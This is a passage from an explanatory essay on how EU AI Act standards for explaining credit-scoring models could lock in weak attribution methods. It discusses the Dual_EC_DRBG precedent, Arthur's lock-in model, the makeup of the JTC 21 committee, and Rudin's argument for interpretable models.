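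Software defaults fill in whatever a standard leaves open. Suppose a standard required feature attributions but did not specify what to compare the applicant with. The developers of the most popular package would in effect decide whether her short credit history got a share of 0.5 or 0.055 when they chose its default setting, and few lenders would notice that a choice had been made.

Definitions can have a similar effect. If a cited standard used ISO/IEC's definition of an explanation, which includes justifications, a program could qualify by writing sensible reasons for a decision without examining how the model made it. Such a program would be cheaper to build than one that identified the decision's real causes, so it would have a market advantage.

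A list of named methods can influence which ones people use even if it isn't compulsory, since a compliance officer can more easily defend a listed method than a new one. But a listed method can stay in use after a serious weakness is found, as one did in cryptography. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four approved ways of generating random numbers. A year later, the Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson showed that whoever had chosen the constants in one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, could have kept a secret value that would let them predict its output. Although the other three generators were available, the security company RSA kept Dual_EC_DRBG as the default in a widely used toolkit until 2013, and NIST did not move to drop it from the standard until 2014.

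### The first cited standard

So far, only one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, gives a presumption of conformity. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard specifies how AI providers should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. A supplier of credit software can use it to show that its quality management meets the Act's requirements. The presumption does not extend to whether a loan officer can interpret the software's output, because that falls under a different article and a standard that is still a draft.

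The other standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. They responded with a faster procedure in October 2025.

Normally, a committee revises a draft after the public enquiry, and the members then vote on the final text. Under the new measures, CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to form a small group of experts already active in the work. This group finishes six of the most delayed drafts before the larger working groups give their final comments. Outsiders can still object during the enquiry, but if the members skip the final vote, outsiders' comments can't be addressed until the next edition.

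The two bodies wanted the standards to be available by the end of 2026. They will miss that date for most of the standards, since the enquiry on human oversight closed only in October and the one on bias opened that month. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, estimate that companies need at least 12 months to comply with a standard, so the supplier of credit software would need the final texts now to be ready for December 2027. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of an AI industry association, so he has an interest in the estimate, but a year is not obviously too long.

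If a cited standard turns out to be weak, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it. The Commission may then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. But someone first has to show that the standard falls short, which is hard for a standard on explanations when there is no agreed way to measure them.

### Could a weak method become permanent?

Economists have studied how an inferior technology can win. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled buyers who choose between two technologies one after another. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Let a and b be what A and B are worth on their own merits to a buyer who prefers B, and r the benefit of each earlier user. This buyer still chooses A if

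n(A) − n(B) > (b − a) / r

where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier users. Suppose A is the attribution package, worth 6 to our supplier, and B is the counterfactual search, worth 10. Each earlier user adds 0.1, because the documentation improves and trained staff are easier to find. The supplier then chooses A once it is more than 40 users ahead. From that point on, companies of both types choose A, and its lead can only grow. Chance decides who gets that lead, since it depends on the order in which the buyers arrive.

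If a cited standard names the attribution package, and the legal safety is worth 5, the supplier will choose the package even if the search is up to 9 users ahead. A committee, rather than chance, then decides which tool becomes usual, which is an improvement only if the committee can tell which tool is better.

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that typists learned this layout because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it, so it survived although a better one existed. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout weak, and Dvorak himself may have influenced some of the trials it came from. The case shows how a standard can persist, but the evidence that the worse layout won is poor.

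On technical grounds, explanation methods should be easier to replace than keyboard layouts, although people spend time learning both. Loan officers get used to one kind of chart, and examiners learn what to ask about it. But one lender's letters do not have to be compatible with another's, whereas a keyboard has to suit typists who may have trained elsewhere. A supplier can also run two explanation tools on the same model and compare them for months before switching.

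Explanation methods may also be harder to replace because an applicant who receives a false explanation usually has no way of knowing it is false, whereas anyone can compare two keyboards by timing their typing. The people harmed by a poor method would therefore put up little resistance to it. In this field, the danger is that a poor method stays in use more because there is no visible reason to switch than because of the cost of switching, and a legal presumption would increase that danger.

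### Who writes the standards

JTC 21, the committee responsible for the European standards, does not publish its members' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, searched online profiles for *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society.

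The European Commission points to a questionnaire that the committee launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. The two counts may differ less than they appear to, because consultants could have called themselves independent in the questionnaire while the campaign group counted them with industry. People who advertise their committee work online may also differ from those who do not. The Commission has no official figures that would settle the matter.

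Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced nearly the same opinion and turned out to share a line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that drafting often starts from an empty page, so those who bring an existing company policy can shape the draft. A company that already used the attribution package would naturally offer a text that fitted it. However, an organisation for small businesses leads the working group on quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

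Critics object most that these committees have to answer questions that more engineering knowledge would not settle, such as how many false refusal letters are tolerable, or whether an explanation should mainly serve the loan officer or the applicant. *Standardised bias* describes a dilemma that some commentators see in the parallel case of bias. A standards body either decides such questions itself, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or seeks agreement among groups whose interests may be irreconcilable.

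The draft standard on bias partly avoids the dilemma by leaving the choice to the provider. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, explains that before testing, providers would choose and justify a measure of fairness for each risk and decide what errors they will tolerate, so they could not pick a flattering measure afterwards. But Napolitano objects that the people affected cannot contest these choices, because the record goes to the authorities and not to them.

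The Commission defends the process by arguing that technical standards need industry's expertise and that companies are their main users. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards, but she suggested ways for it to push the standards bodies towards more openness. The Commission has also proposed a new regulation on standardisation, which includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). These requirements would make it easier to see who had argued for a given explanation method, though the proposal is not yet law.

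### Now, later or in stages

People who want standards soon can argue that the duties begin in December 2027 whether or not anyone has agreed on a test, and that a small supplier can less easily afford lawyers to argue its case than a large one. Arthur's model supports another argument. Users can settle on a weak method without any standard, so delay does not keep the choice open. If the attribution package gains 40 users while the committee waits for better science, a later standard will have to overcome that lead.

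The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows what to require. For this reason, NIST put explainability among the topics least ready for standards, and it warned that a premature standard could be incoherent. Different faithfulness tests rank the same methods in opposite orders, so a committee that chose one test today might reward the wrong method and give it legal protection. The faster European procedure adds to this risk. In the meantime, the Commission could help suppliers by issuing guidance, which is easier to change than a standard. It has said it might do so, but as of February 2026 it was not planning to write binding specifications of its own.

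A compromise is to standardise reporting first and add pass marks later. The evaluation cards that Gipiškis and Kurasova propose would fit this approach, and so would a record like the one in the draft on bias. Regulators would gradually learn what error rates are achievable, which they need to know before setting a reasonable limit.

The effect of a standard depends largely on what companies must report. A supplier that had to record only its method and settings would be in the middle column of the table, with legal protection for explanations that nobody had checked. If it also had to report how often the change named in a letter led to approval, the report would show whether its letters were right. Testers can check this by running the model again, so researchers do not need to agree on a general measure of faithfulness. A reporting standard for claims of this kind could reasonably come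 now, but the argument for waiting is stronger for claims that still lack an agreed definition, such as "sex played no part in the decision".

### Requiring readable models instead

Rudin (2019) would avoid most of this dispute by using interpretable models. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, she argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model in every case would make the original model unnecessary. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether her case is one of them. An interpretable model does not have this problem, because its own rule is the explanation.

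A list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can draw on more than 130 factors. This is Rudin's best-known counterexample to the usual objection that readable models predict less well. Rules based on sex and age are open to legal challenge, but anyone who reads this list can see that it contains them.

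Evidence from lending is similar. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition to explain models of credit risk. Chen, Rudin and colleagues instead entered a readable model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. A broader study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), compared seven kinds of additive model, which add up a separate curve for each input, with seven common machine-learning models on 20 sets of tabular data. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability across 68,500 runs.

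The earlier lender's rule fits on a scorecard that gives one point for high debt and one for a short history. The lender refuses anyone with two points. The stricter lender would use the same scorecard but refuse anyone with even one point. With the scorecards, unlike the equal Shapley values, the refused applicant can see at once which lender would approve her if she paid down her debt.

The argument is weaker for images and language, where single inputs such as pixels mean little alone. Rudin points to networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples, for instance by finding that a bird's head "looks like" the head of a known species. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that such a network may treat parts as similar when a person would not, and that image compression can affect the comparison. These networks may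 therefore give users a plausible but misleading reason, as some heat maps do.

Researchers are also trying to build readable language models. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) built a model that passes its information through units representing named concepts. It classified text about as well as ordinary models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models with most connections set to zero. They could trace how these models did simple tasks, such as closing a quotation, but training and running them took far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability. Nobody has built a readable equivalent of a leading language model.

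A readable model also does not guarantee that people will use it well. In the apartment-price experiments, participants who saw the formula were worse at correcting an obvious error. A lender with a scorecard still has to choose which reasons to put in a letter, and the order of those reasons can depend on the comparison group. A standard would also need to define when a model stops being readable, since a scorecard with 300 lines is too long for anyone to follow.

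Rudin offers two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban a black-box model wherever a readable one performs equally well. The milder would require anyone who sells a black-box model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. For credit scoring, the evidence supports at least the milder rule. A standards body could write that rule without agreeing on how to measure explanations, because it requires only a measure of accuracy. A supplier could undermine the rule by putting little effort into the readable model, but the standard could prevent this by letting an independent team build the alternative from the same data.
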